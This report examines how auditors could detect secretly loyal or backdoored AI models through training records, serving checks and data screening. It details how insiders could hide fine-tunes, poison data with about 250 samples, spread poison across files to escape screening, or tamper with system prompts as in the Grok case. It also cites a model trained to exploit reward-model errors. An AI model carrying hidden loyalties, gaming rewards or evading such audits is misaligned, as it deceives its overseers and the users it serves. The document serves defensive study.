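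6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one accelerator would need 15,000 seconds, or about 4 hours. Sixty-four accelerators would need about four minutes. Roughly 24,000 such runs would fit in the unexplained time. To rule out even one, the auditor would have to account for all but about one part in 1.7 million of the total.

Ten million tokens may be too few to train a loyalty into a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used 60,237 synthetic conversations to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. If those conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, training the model in this example on them would take about 70 accelerator-hours, which is still less than a thousandth of the unexplained time.

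The accounting rules out much larger runs. In 100,000 hours, the accelerators could train this model on about 240 billion tokens, so nobody could have secretly repeated a pre-training run of several trillion. But even the explained hours are uncertain, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that the company declares as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an auditor accepts repeated calculations as the explanation without testing it, an insider could hide other work in the difference.

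A power meter outside the machines doesn't rely on the company's own counters, but it measures computation only roughly. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an NVIDIA A100 used per operation varied by a factor of two even within one number format, mostly because of the values the chip was multiplying. A company could therefore use less energy than expected on its declared work and use the difference for hidden work. In their worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than declared work.) With the most favourable restrictions, including a re-run of the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for a whole cluster, it would allow about 425,000 hidden accelerator-hours in this example, more than four times what the bookkeeping left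 unexplained.

Compute accounting therefore can't rule out a hidden fine-tune. But hidden weights have no effect until someone uses them, so a stronger test is to check that the weights in use have a complete lineage.

### Innocent gaps and serious ones

Honest companies make record-keeping mistakes, and an auditor who treats every gap as fraud will soon have no time for the gaps that matter. She should ask the company to explain each mismatch, work out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and look for that evidence herself.

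A crashed run is probably the most common innocent gap in a provenance record. The scheduler might show a six-hour job with no recorded result, and the company might say that a faulty memory chip stopped it. If so, the hardware log should contain an error from when the job stopped, and the restarted job should begin from a checkpoint already in the record. The auditor should also check that nobody later used any weights the crashed job saved.

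Late fixes are harder to judge. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was live, whether engineers made any emergency fixes and who authorised them, but such details are often scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. A similar problem could arise in training if engineers repaired a grader overnight at update 612 and logged the change two days later. The auditor could run both versions of the grader on the stored outputs. The old version should reproduce the scores before update 612, and the new version the rest. If neither version reproduces the scores for updates 640 to 655, the company's account is incomplete.

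A renamed file is the easiest to trace, because renaming doesn't change its hash. If a program also changed the file's layout, the auditor can compare the hashes of the individual records instead.

Auditors should grade a gap by what it could conceal and whether it could have affected a model in use. By this standard, a missing file of 500 records in the deployed model's lineage is much worse than thousands of untidily logged accelerator-hours.

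| Grade | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | A renamed file with the same hash | Note it |
| Minor | A late entry that independent evidence confirms | Have the company correct it, and count repeats |
| Serious | A training job that nobody can explain, with no sign that anyone used its weights | Investigate the team and period, and search for copies of the weights |
| Critical | A deployed model with an unrecorded parent, or two conflicting tree heads | Ask the company to withdraw the model until it has resolved the gap |

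Some gaps will stay ambiguous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out increasingly forceful responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection, and in extreme cases a demand to switch off the computers. The IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting a nuclear facility's entire inventory. Because a recount is slow and expensive, the prospect of one gives an operator a reason to keep good records. The paper also suggests partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter anyone from splitting one large violation into many small ones. An auditor can watch for this by grouping minor gaps by person and dataset, since five lost files with the same approver are more worrying than five with nothing in common.

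### No complete lineage, no service

The company can enforce the lineage test before each release instead of waiting for an audit. Under this serving rule, a machine may load a model for users only if an unbroken chain of signed entries links its weights to the starting checkpoint. A program can check the chain, and would have blocked f3a8 in the example above because one of its ancestors has no entry.

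The rule makes a hidden fine-tune much less useful. An insider can still get four accelerator-hours to run one, but the record won't account for the resulting weights. To use them, he must either pass them off as the output of a recorded step, which a re-run might expose, or get them past the loading check. The auditor no longer has to find every secret run in the data centre if she can be confident that the check works.

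The rule has to cover everything the company adds to the weights, including adapters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker could put a backdoor's password in the system prompt, which would make a model misbehave even though its weights match the approved hash. Unauthorised prompt changes have already happened. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

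A company can't honestly reconstruct the lineage of a model it trained before it kept records. It could serve that model under a public exception to the rule, with an end date, and the auditor should say plainly that she can't vouch for the model.

### Which model is answering?

A complete lineage for f3a8 is of little use if the servers run something else. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of models that companies offer over the internet, points out that the model name a service gives is only a claim, and that the service may be running an older checkpoint or a cheaper substitute. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the audited services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights.

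An auditor with access to the building can choose servers at random and hash the weights they have loaded. Banerjee and Aarne write that this check would ideally use a hardware-enforced channel, since an administrator could otherwise program the server to return the expected hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue signed receipts for their work. These receipts could show that a deployed model has already passed an audit.

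An outside auditor has only the model's answers. Telling one well-known model from another is fairly easy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, but it also reports another team's conclusion that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. Closed models are harder to audit because outsiders have no reference copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), statistical tests can then only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

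Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a service the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives for the next token. A shift in the average probabilities indicates that something has changed. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. It can't identify the cause, since new chips or software can also shift the averages, but an auditor could compare the date of each change with the release log. If no release or maintenance entry matches, she can ask about that specific gap.

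Chauvin and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and found LoRA changes hard to detect with any method. Lamerton and Roger used LoRA to install loyalties in their models, and the finished models' predictions on ordinary conversations were almost the same as the original's. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities this test needs. A company could avoid this test by no longer returning them.

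The auditor can prepare a better test if she is involved before release. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains a small adapter that leaves a hidden statistical mark in the reasoning summaries shown to users. She can later look for the mark without further access. The method reliably detected substitutes of a different family or size, but a secretly fine-tuned copy of the marked model might well keep the mark. The adapter also changes what the model writes, so it needs its own entry in the record.

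### Commitments for each answer

A company can also commit to how it produced each answer. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose the following procedure:

1. The company publishes a commitment to a reference model.
2. For every request, the server saves the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens, and sends the user a commitment to them along with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once she has an answer, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.
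4. The company proves how far the saved scores were from those of the reference model.

Rounding normally causes small differences. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, only 0.017% of tokens differed by more than 0.1 on the distance scale that Guo and colleagues used. The share rose to 1.7% when the server used lower precision and to 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model answered instead. Saving and committing to the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as ordinary answers, but the company needs only a few thousand proofs a day. The prototype produced them in a secure enclave, so the auditor also has to trust the chip maker.

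Guo and colleagues designed this method to catch companies that save money by serving a worse model. They assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attacks that cost the company more than honest service. A secret loyalty doesn't fit those assumptions, because its principal might pay extra to serve an altered model to a single ministry and the approved one to everyone else. If the altered model handled one request in 100,000, an auditor who checked 3,000 random requests would have a 3% chance of sampling one it had handled. Customers who are likely targets should therefore demand proofs for some of their own conversations. The tests also covered only smaller or lower-precision substitutes, so it isn't clear how well the method would recognise a lightly fine-tuned copy.

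*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a scheme in which the company commits to a sample of the model's internal activity. The server records which of a large set of known patterns were most active at each token, and publishes a Merkle root of these records with its answer. The auditor chooses which tokens to inspect only after the root is published. In an older scheme, the auditor requested the evidence after receiving the answer, so a company could use one model to answer users and another to respond to the auditor's checks.

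The new method rejected all 17 attempts to pass off a substitute, on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and added about 2% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests at once. Liu doesn't claim that it would detect full retraining of a model, and nobody has tested it at 70 billion parameters or more. A company could also run both models, send the user the substitute's answer and commit to the approved model's activity. In Liu's tests this cost about as much as honest service, so a company wouldn't profit from using a cheaper substitute this way, but the cost wouldn't deter someone whose aim is influence.

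Liu also describes AFTUNE, a system that records traces during both fine-tuning and serving and re-checks a sample of them inside an enclave. It could link the two halves of an audit, but it adds 14% to 83% overhead. Zero-knowledge proofs of individual answers are even slower. *From Models to Services* reports that one system takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

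All of these methods compare the served model with a reference, and the company chooses the reference. If the company commits to poisoned weights and then serves them faithfully, the model will pass every test. The auditor must therefore check that the reference hash matches the final hash in the lineage she traced. If the company converts the weights before serving them, she must also verify the conversion.

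### Models that only employees use

Companies use some models internally for months before release, and never release others. These models may have more influence over the company than the public ones, because they can write its software, generate its training data and grade its experiments. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an AI system with goals of its own would have many opportunities to tamper with its successor's training if a company used it for AI research without safeguards. A model with a secret loyalty would have the same opportunities. If the serving rule covered only public releases, an insider could install the loyalty in an internal model, which could then poison the next public model through data that people had properly approved.

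Researchers may need to try dozens of experimental checkpoints in a day, and collecting several signatures for each would stall their work. A workable rule would let any checkpoint run in an isolated test environment as long as software automatically logs its hash and parent. The company would require a complete signed lineage before a model could change shared code, use company credentials or produce anything that enters training.

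Outside tests can't reach these models, so the auditor needs accounts on the internal network, preferably under ordinary employees' names. She should also look for models being run outside the official internal service. Loading the model in the running example requires reading 2 TB of weights from storage, and the access log should record who read them and on which machines. She can compare those machines with the list of approved internal deployments.

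She can also work from the manifests. The entry for demos-017 includes 5be0…19d3, the hash of the model that generated the demonstrations. That model may never have been released publicly, but its output helped train one that was, so she should trace its lineage as well. If no lineage is recorded, she should report the gap in her findings on the public model.

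## Searching the recorded data for a hidden purpose

Once the auditor has traced every ancestor of the deployed model and resolved every gap, she knows which data produced the model. But an insider may have logged a poisoned file correctly and got two colleagues to approve it. To find that file, she has to examine the data itself, and there is good evidence that having the data helps.

### What the data adds to an audit

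*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to find a model's hidden objective. Researchers at Anthropic trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including exploiting their errors. Four teams, who knew neither the objective nor the training method, had three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The training data included documents about the reward models' errors, which gave the successful teams a direct clue.

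The experiment had only four teams, and the successful ones had the model's weights as well as its training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of each kind of access separately in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and asked it to rate the risk of 13 fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each model. Eight of the models were harmful, although each of their training examples looked harmless on its own. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful models when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models.

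| What the agent could do | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Use the full set of tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent used the training data to decide what to ask. In one audit, it read three training examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and sent an encoded harmful request to the original model and the fine-tuned one. Only the fine-tuned model complied. Without the data, the agent would have had no reason to try that cipher.

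The percentages are rough, because there were only 100 audits of harmless models and some larger sets of tools did worse than smaller ones. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so a newer model might catch more. Egler and colleagues studied outsiders who upload data to a company's fine-tuning service, not insiders. But the result agrees with Lamerton and Roger's finding that screening the dataset picked out planted examples where questioning the model helped little.

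When given only the data, the agent struggled if harmful examples made up just 1% of a dataset. An insider could poison a much smaller share of the data.

### Two hundred and fifty records in a million

Suppose 250 of the million demonstrations and preferences in the running example (0.025%) are harmful. If the auditor reads 1,000 records at random, she has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one harmful record, the same as her chance of finding at least one of 250 replaced records by opening 1,000. A computer can check hashes quickly, but reading is much slower. A record of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, or six minutes' reading, so 1,000 records would take 100 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, she would have to read about 12,000 records, which would take 30 weeks of full-time work.

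She also has to recognise a harmful record when she sees one. A single odd answer could easily be an annotator's mistake, and her chance of finding two or more harmful records among the 1,000 is under 3%.

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

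Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the case here. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

All of these backdoors were simple, with a fixed trigger. A loyalty that requires judgement may well take many more examples, and nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened one of the backdoors. But if the number of examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant, a larger dataset favours the attacker. With ten million records instead of one million, the auditor's sample of 1,000 would have a 2.5% chance of including any of the attacker's 250.

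Software can scan every record. A screening model that flags 90% of the harmful records and 1% of the harmless ones would flag 225 harmful records and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged record in 45 would be harmful. Reading 100 of the flagged records would take the auditor ten hours and give an 89% chance of seeing at least one harmful record. A filter with the same error rates would discard about 10,000 good records, whereas a false alarm in an audit only adds reading time.

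Screening also works better on post-training data than on pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, an attacker would need to plant about 250,000, which would be only 0.00029% of a pre-training corpus of 100 trillion tokens. In the running example, 250,000 records would be a quarter of the dataset, and somebody would surely notice. This assumes the attacker can't test records against the filter first, which an insider might be able to do.

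### Traits that pass through numbers

Sometimes recorded data contains no sign of its purpose that a reader could recognise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student was never given the instruction about owls, but it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

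Skills can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters accurately answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. *Beyond Owls* also reports that backdoors can pass between models.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In their explanation, the teacher is a slightly altered copy of that base. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated subject, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the teacher's did. A student with different starting weights can learn to produce the same numbers without its weights moving in that direction.

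Later results mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and the letter-counting skill did not pass to a student with a different base model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between unrelated models. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The first three rows below are for 160-million-parameter Pythia models, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

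| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters for ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of a small adapter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that it is an artefact. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with the smallest adapter, and 3% when all its weights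 were trained. But full training also passed on the preference when the dataset was far larger. A company that trains all its model's weights therefore has some protection, but shouldn't count on it with a large synthetic dataset.

The identity of the model that generated a dataset may be an auditor's only visible sign of danger. Suppose that demos-017 contained 40,000 arithmetic exercises. She would learn nothing from reading them, but she could use the manifest's generator field to find out whether the model that wrote them shared a base with the one the company was training, and whether the generating model's own history was clean. If the field were blank, she would have no reason to single out this file from other sets of exercises. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to be especially careful with data that came from the model they are training, which is common because companies often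 use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

An auditor needs the generator's training data as well as the generator, because testing the generator's behaviour does not show how much of a bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the start or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that opened with the preference passed on much less of it.

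In one form of training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way too, with less training. A company that kept only the text would have only the student's own harmless-looking writing, so it has to list the teacher's weights as an input, as it would a reward model.

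The auditor can also use the record to work out how to test for a hidden trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when it was tested with the same prompt, but only about 1% did when the prompt called it Qwen. An auditor who didn't know the training prompt could easily have passed this model.

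Companies can also weaken subliminal learning. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teacher models mostly suppressed it. A company that mixes teachers needs to log which one generated each record, not only each file.

### From a behaviour back to a file

Some poisoned data has passed filters whose designers knew what to look for, so a company can't rely on catching it all before training. If the model later does something suspicious, the record gives investigators a fixed set of data to search.

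Suppose a user reports that the model recommends one defence contractor whenever a conversation mentions a particular ministry. The auditor can start by searching all the stored text for both names. If most matches are in one file, she can look up its entry to see where the file came from and which model wrote it, then check the other files from that source.

The company's log of changes to the data narrows the search further. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every filter and transformation so that investigators can tell which one introduced the poison. If the vendor's original file is clean and the version after "formatting" is not, the auditor should question whoever ran the formatting program.

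A text search fails if the harmful records never mention the ministry or the contractor. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data and the model learns them by generalising from other examples. In such cases the auditor needs data attribution, which estimates how much each record contributed to a behaviour.

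One approach uses gradients. The gradient ∇L(d) is a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on record d. In the simplest kind of training, reading record d changes the weights by −η∇L(d), where η is the learning rate. If b is an example of the suspicious behaviour, the loss on b therefore changes by about

−η ∇L(b) · ∇L(d)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Imagine a model with only two weights, with ∇L(b) = (3, 1) and η = 0.01. A record with gradient (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it lowers the loss on b by about 0.07 and makes the behaviour more likely. A record with gradient (−1, 3) gives 0, so it has almost no effect. The auditor calculates this for every record at several stored checkpoints and reads the highest scorers first.

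Scoring all million records at one checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as training on them once. The scores are only estimates, and if 250 records each contributed a little, none of them may stand out. The auditor can test a suspicion by going back to the last checkpoint before the model trained on the suspect file, retraining without that file and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This is simplest for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the retrained model would write different answers, so its later training would differ in other ways too.

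Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem how to find the samples responsible for a known behaviour. They consider this more tractable than general filtering, partly because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. However, an auditor can't trace a behaviour she doesn't know about, such as one that depends on a password nobody has found. She can still search for the password, for instance by listing unusual strings that recur in otherwise unrelated records.

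### The same data with better tools

An insider can test poisoned data against the company's current filters, but not against those that researchers will invent later, which is one reason to keep the data. Newer tools have already made progress on Phantom Transfer, the poisoning method that Andrew Draganov and colleagues published in February 2026 and that defeated a fully informed judge. By September, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) had shown how to find signs of the hidden bias by examining a whole dataset instead of individual records. The method combines the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of all the answers, compares them with those of a clean model's answers to the same prompts, and looks for the words closest to the difference. When the researchers had a clean version of the teacher model, a word related to the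 bias was almost always among the 20 closest.

Averaging over many records can reveal poisoning that reading them would miss. Suppose the poison shifts some measure of each record by 0.02, while ordinary records vary with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could see that shift in a single record. But the random error in an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records. For a file of 40,000 records, that is 1/√40,000 = 0.005, so the shift is four times as large as the error.

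If the auditor averaged all million records, the same file would shift the average by only 0.0008, which is less than the random error of 0.001. She therefore has to know which records share a source. The manifest shows this, and it also identifies the generator whose clean version she should look for. When the researchers didn't know which model was the teacher, their method did worse, though still well above chance.

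The method has not solved the problem. The researchers tested it only on datasets with a single bias and every record poisoned. It often identifies a general category rather than the exact target, and it doesn't show whether the data is biased for or against the target. An insider who spread 250 poisoned records across 25 files would probably escape detection.

Repeating a search can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a screening model could read all the demonstrations and preferences in the running example for $2,000. Reading the reinforcement-learning outputs would cost $200,000, so the company might repeat that part only after the tools improve greatly.

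### Can an approver plead ignorance?

People who favour detailed records argue that the records deter insiders. The entry for demos-017 names two approvers, dana-r and li-w, and neither can later deny signing it unless someone else had access to their keys. Later searches add to an insider's risk of being caught. If each year's search had an independent 10% chance of exposing a poisoned file, the chance over five years would be 41%. The true figure could be much lower, since a file that evades one search tool may evade similar ones.

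An approver can say she didn't know the data contained a hidden trait, and she may be telling the truth. Nobody reads 40,000 records before signing, and an honest reviewer who did would still miss a trait hidden in arithmetic exercises. An insider could also choose an approver who is busy or trusting and let her take the blame.

The company can make this excuse less useful by asking approvers to sign a statement of who requested the file, which screening tools they ran, and how many records they read. An approver can still claim she didn't know the file was poisoned, but she can't claim not to know whether she ran the screening tools. Investigators will also know who requested the file and can question that person too.

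Patterns can count against an approver too. Suppose that three of the 25 files turn out to be poisoned, and that one person approved all three but only five files in total. If the poisoned files had nothing to do with who approved them, the chance of this would be

(5 × 4 × 3) / (25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.4%

A suspicious pattern in the files one approver signed would justify looking at her messages and at who asked her to sign, but it would not prove guilt. She might handle all the files from one dishonest vendor, and among many approvers, somebody will occasionally have such a pattern by chance.

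The deterrent is therefore probably strong against crude poisoning, because an approver who claimed not to have noticed it would seem careless at best. It is much weaker against poisoned data that no reviewer could have recognised. It also works only on people who expect to face consequences. An insider who hopes to gain lasting power from the model may not care what an audit finds five years later.

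## How company leadership could get round the record

The insider with the most to gain from a loyal model may be the person who pays for the record and appoints the staff who keep it. The scheme relies on six assumptions, and a chief executive could use their authority to break any of them. The danger depends on who else would have to take part. Accomplices would know the purpose and have to keep it secret. Other staff would carry out an odd order without asking about it, but could later describe it to an investigator.

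### Every run passes through the logger

A chief executive could declare a project confidential and give it computers that the logging software doesn't cover. Secret work for a government would be a believable reason.

The company can remove this excuse in advance by making rules that allow no exemption for secrecy, since a confidential project can log commitments to its inputs without revealing the inputs. A training cluster without log entries then breaks the rules whatever its purpose, and the technicians who run it can recognise the breach without knowing anything about the project.

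A hidden fine-tune might need only one accomplice, an engineer who can prepare the data and run the job. By the earlier estimate, it could take as little as four accelerator-hours, so colleagues might not notice it. A separate cluster is harder to hide because purchasing staff, accountants and technicians all know it exists. They would have no reason to be suspicious, but an auditor could compare the company's equipment purchases with the machines the logger covers.

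The weights also have to reach users. Under the serving rule, that would require someone to enter a false lineage or weaken the loading check, so the executive would probably need to recruit or mislead a second engineer.

### The logger's code is honest

The executive could instead order the engineers who maintain the logger to make it skip certain jobs. This kind of exemption can require only a few people, as it did at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

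FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and its software automatically sold a customer's holdings if the collateral fell too low. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on the exchange. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, alleges that engineers, at Bankman-Fried's direction, wrote code in August 2019, and updated it in May 2020, that let Alameda's account fall below zero. It also alleges that they exempted Alameda from the automatic sales in May and August 2020 and repeatedly raised its line of credit, eventually to more than $65 billion.

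Bankman-Fried told Congress in May 2022 that the software was "safe, tested and conservative" but didn't mention the exemption, according to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022). Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* recounts that FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, later said he and Bankman-Fried had given Alameda "special privileges" in the code. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and an appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (ABI, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026).

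The SEC describes an inner circle of four: Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda. Singh managed about 20 other engineers, and Alameda had about 30 employees. Another regulator, the CFTC (2022), alleged that only "a small circle of insiders" knew about the use of customers' money. A rule requiring two engineers to approve every code change would not have helped, because Wang and Singh could have approved each other's work.

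Even an honest reviewer might have approved some of this code. The SEC accepts that Wang and Singh did not originally write it so that Alameda could take customers' money. The feature that allowed negative balances, for example, first applied to accounts that recorded money owed to FTX. Singh learned only gradually how Alameda was using its privileges.

If FTX had kept its code in a log with outside witnesses, nobody could have removed entries later. An investigator who opened the entries for 2020 could have found an exemption for a single customer, with the names of the engineers who signed it, almost two years before the testimony to Congress.

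A witnessed log of payments would have helped with a different allegation. In late 2021, FTX was $50 million short of its $1 billion revenue target. The SEC alleges that Singh backdated a series of transfers to make up the difference, then lied to the auditor about them. In such a log, transfers supposedly made that spring would have been missing from every tree head signed before the end of the year.

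Much of the rest would not have appeared in the log. Customers sent billions of dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, outside the trading software. FTX recorded the resulting debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", and later moved more than $8 billion of it to the account of someone with no apparent connection to Alameda. The log would have preserved these misleading labels exactly. It would not have captured Bankman-Fried's orders, because staff communicated mainly through messaging services that automatically deleted most messages. A witness who saw only hashes would not have noticed any of these problems.

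An AI company should therefore put the logger's own source code in the record and have an outsider hold the hash of the approved version. Attestation could then show which version ran. The auditor could also submit small training jobs under ordinary employees' names and check that they appear in the log. This would reveal a logger that often drops entries, but not one that ignores a single project. Someone has to read the code to find any rule that treats one user, project or machine differently. If an outsider must read and approve each new version, the executive needs that person's cooperation or carelessness as well as an engineer's help.

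### The key holders can refuse

Leaders could dismiss a key holder who won't sign, or avoid a refusal by not telling her what she is signing.

Dismissing a key holder to get a dataset approved is fairly easy to detect if the log includes refusals as well as approvals. Suppose a key holder rejects a dataset on Monday, loses her role on Wednesday, and her replacement approves the same hash on Friday. An auditor can see the whole sequence. To hide it, the executive who dismissed her would have had to persuade her not to record her refusal, and she would then know that he had something to hide. She also has less reason to protect him once he has dismissed her. The company should promise in writing that no severance agreement will stop a key holder from talking to the auditor or a regulator. Threshold keys held partly by outsiders also make dismissal less useful.

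Deception leaves fewer traces. At his trial, Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that FTX's lawyers had been involved in some of the decisions the government called fraudulent. The judge excluded most of this testimony, and the appeals court agreed. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* reports the court's observation that nobody disputed that the lawyers lacked some of the relevant facts about the excluded matters. The court saw a danger that the lawyers' involvement would be used to create a "misplaced air of legality".

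Signatures on a dataset can create the same impression. If five key holders all rely on one false description, the executive can deceive them all without an accomplice among them. More signatures help only if some signers examine the data separately, with their own tools. Even then, they may miss a trait hidden in harmless-looking text.

### The deployed model is the logged one

After the last check, leaders could have someone change the weights on the servers or the prompt used with them. A prompt change to xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly such changes can reach the public.

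At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy, and had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

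The statement didn't name the person responsible or say whether anyone else took part. Users noticed the change the same day because the answers were so out of place. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a prompt that slightly favoured one company in answers about its products.

If the servers had loaded only prompts recorded in a witnessed log, the change would have needed an entry, and investigators could have found its time, its exact wording, the account that made it and the missing approval. Without that enforcement, the person could have bypassed the log too, and an auditor would then have discovered the change only by comparing the prompt on the servers with the last one logged. Either way, the log would not have shown whether someone had ordered the change.

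Publishing the prompts is useful because anyone can now read and criticise them. But outsiders can't confirm that xAI's servers use the published text, and without witnesses xAI could rewrite the repository's history.

No public evidence shows that xAI's leaders were involved in the May change. But if a chief executive had ordered the same edit through the normal process, it would have been authorised, and the log would have contained a complete entry with valid approvals. That entry might later help show who agreed to the edit, but nothing in it would have raised an alarm.

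Some behaviour that favours a leader may not come from any instruction. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a case from July 2025, in which xAI's Grok 4 consulted the views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. A prompt log could not settle whether it was, but a full post-training record might help. If auditors searched all the data and graders and found nothing that taught or rewarded this behaviour, xAI's explanation would be more believable.

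### The auditor is independent

Leaders usually choose the auditor, pay her and decide what she sees. The audit laws described earlier limit this only in part.

Company leadership may not need to corrupt the auditor, because one well-placed person can mislead an honest auditor who gets all her evidence from the company. FTX's financial statements were audited, but according to the SEC they left out Alameda's line of credit. When the auditor asked about the backdated transfers, FTX executive Nishad Singh allegedly supplied false documents.

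The number rises when she gets evidence elsewhere. If she collects tree heads from the five witnesses in the earlier example, leaders can't show her a false history unless at least three of the witnesses sign conflicting versions. If she also has a vendor's invoices and an outside custodian's copy of the data, leaders have to make the false history match those too, or recruit someone at each organisation.

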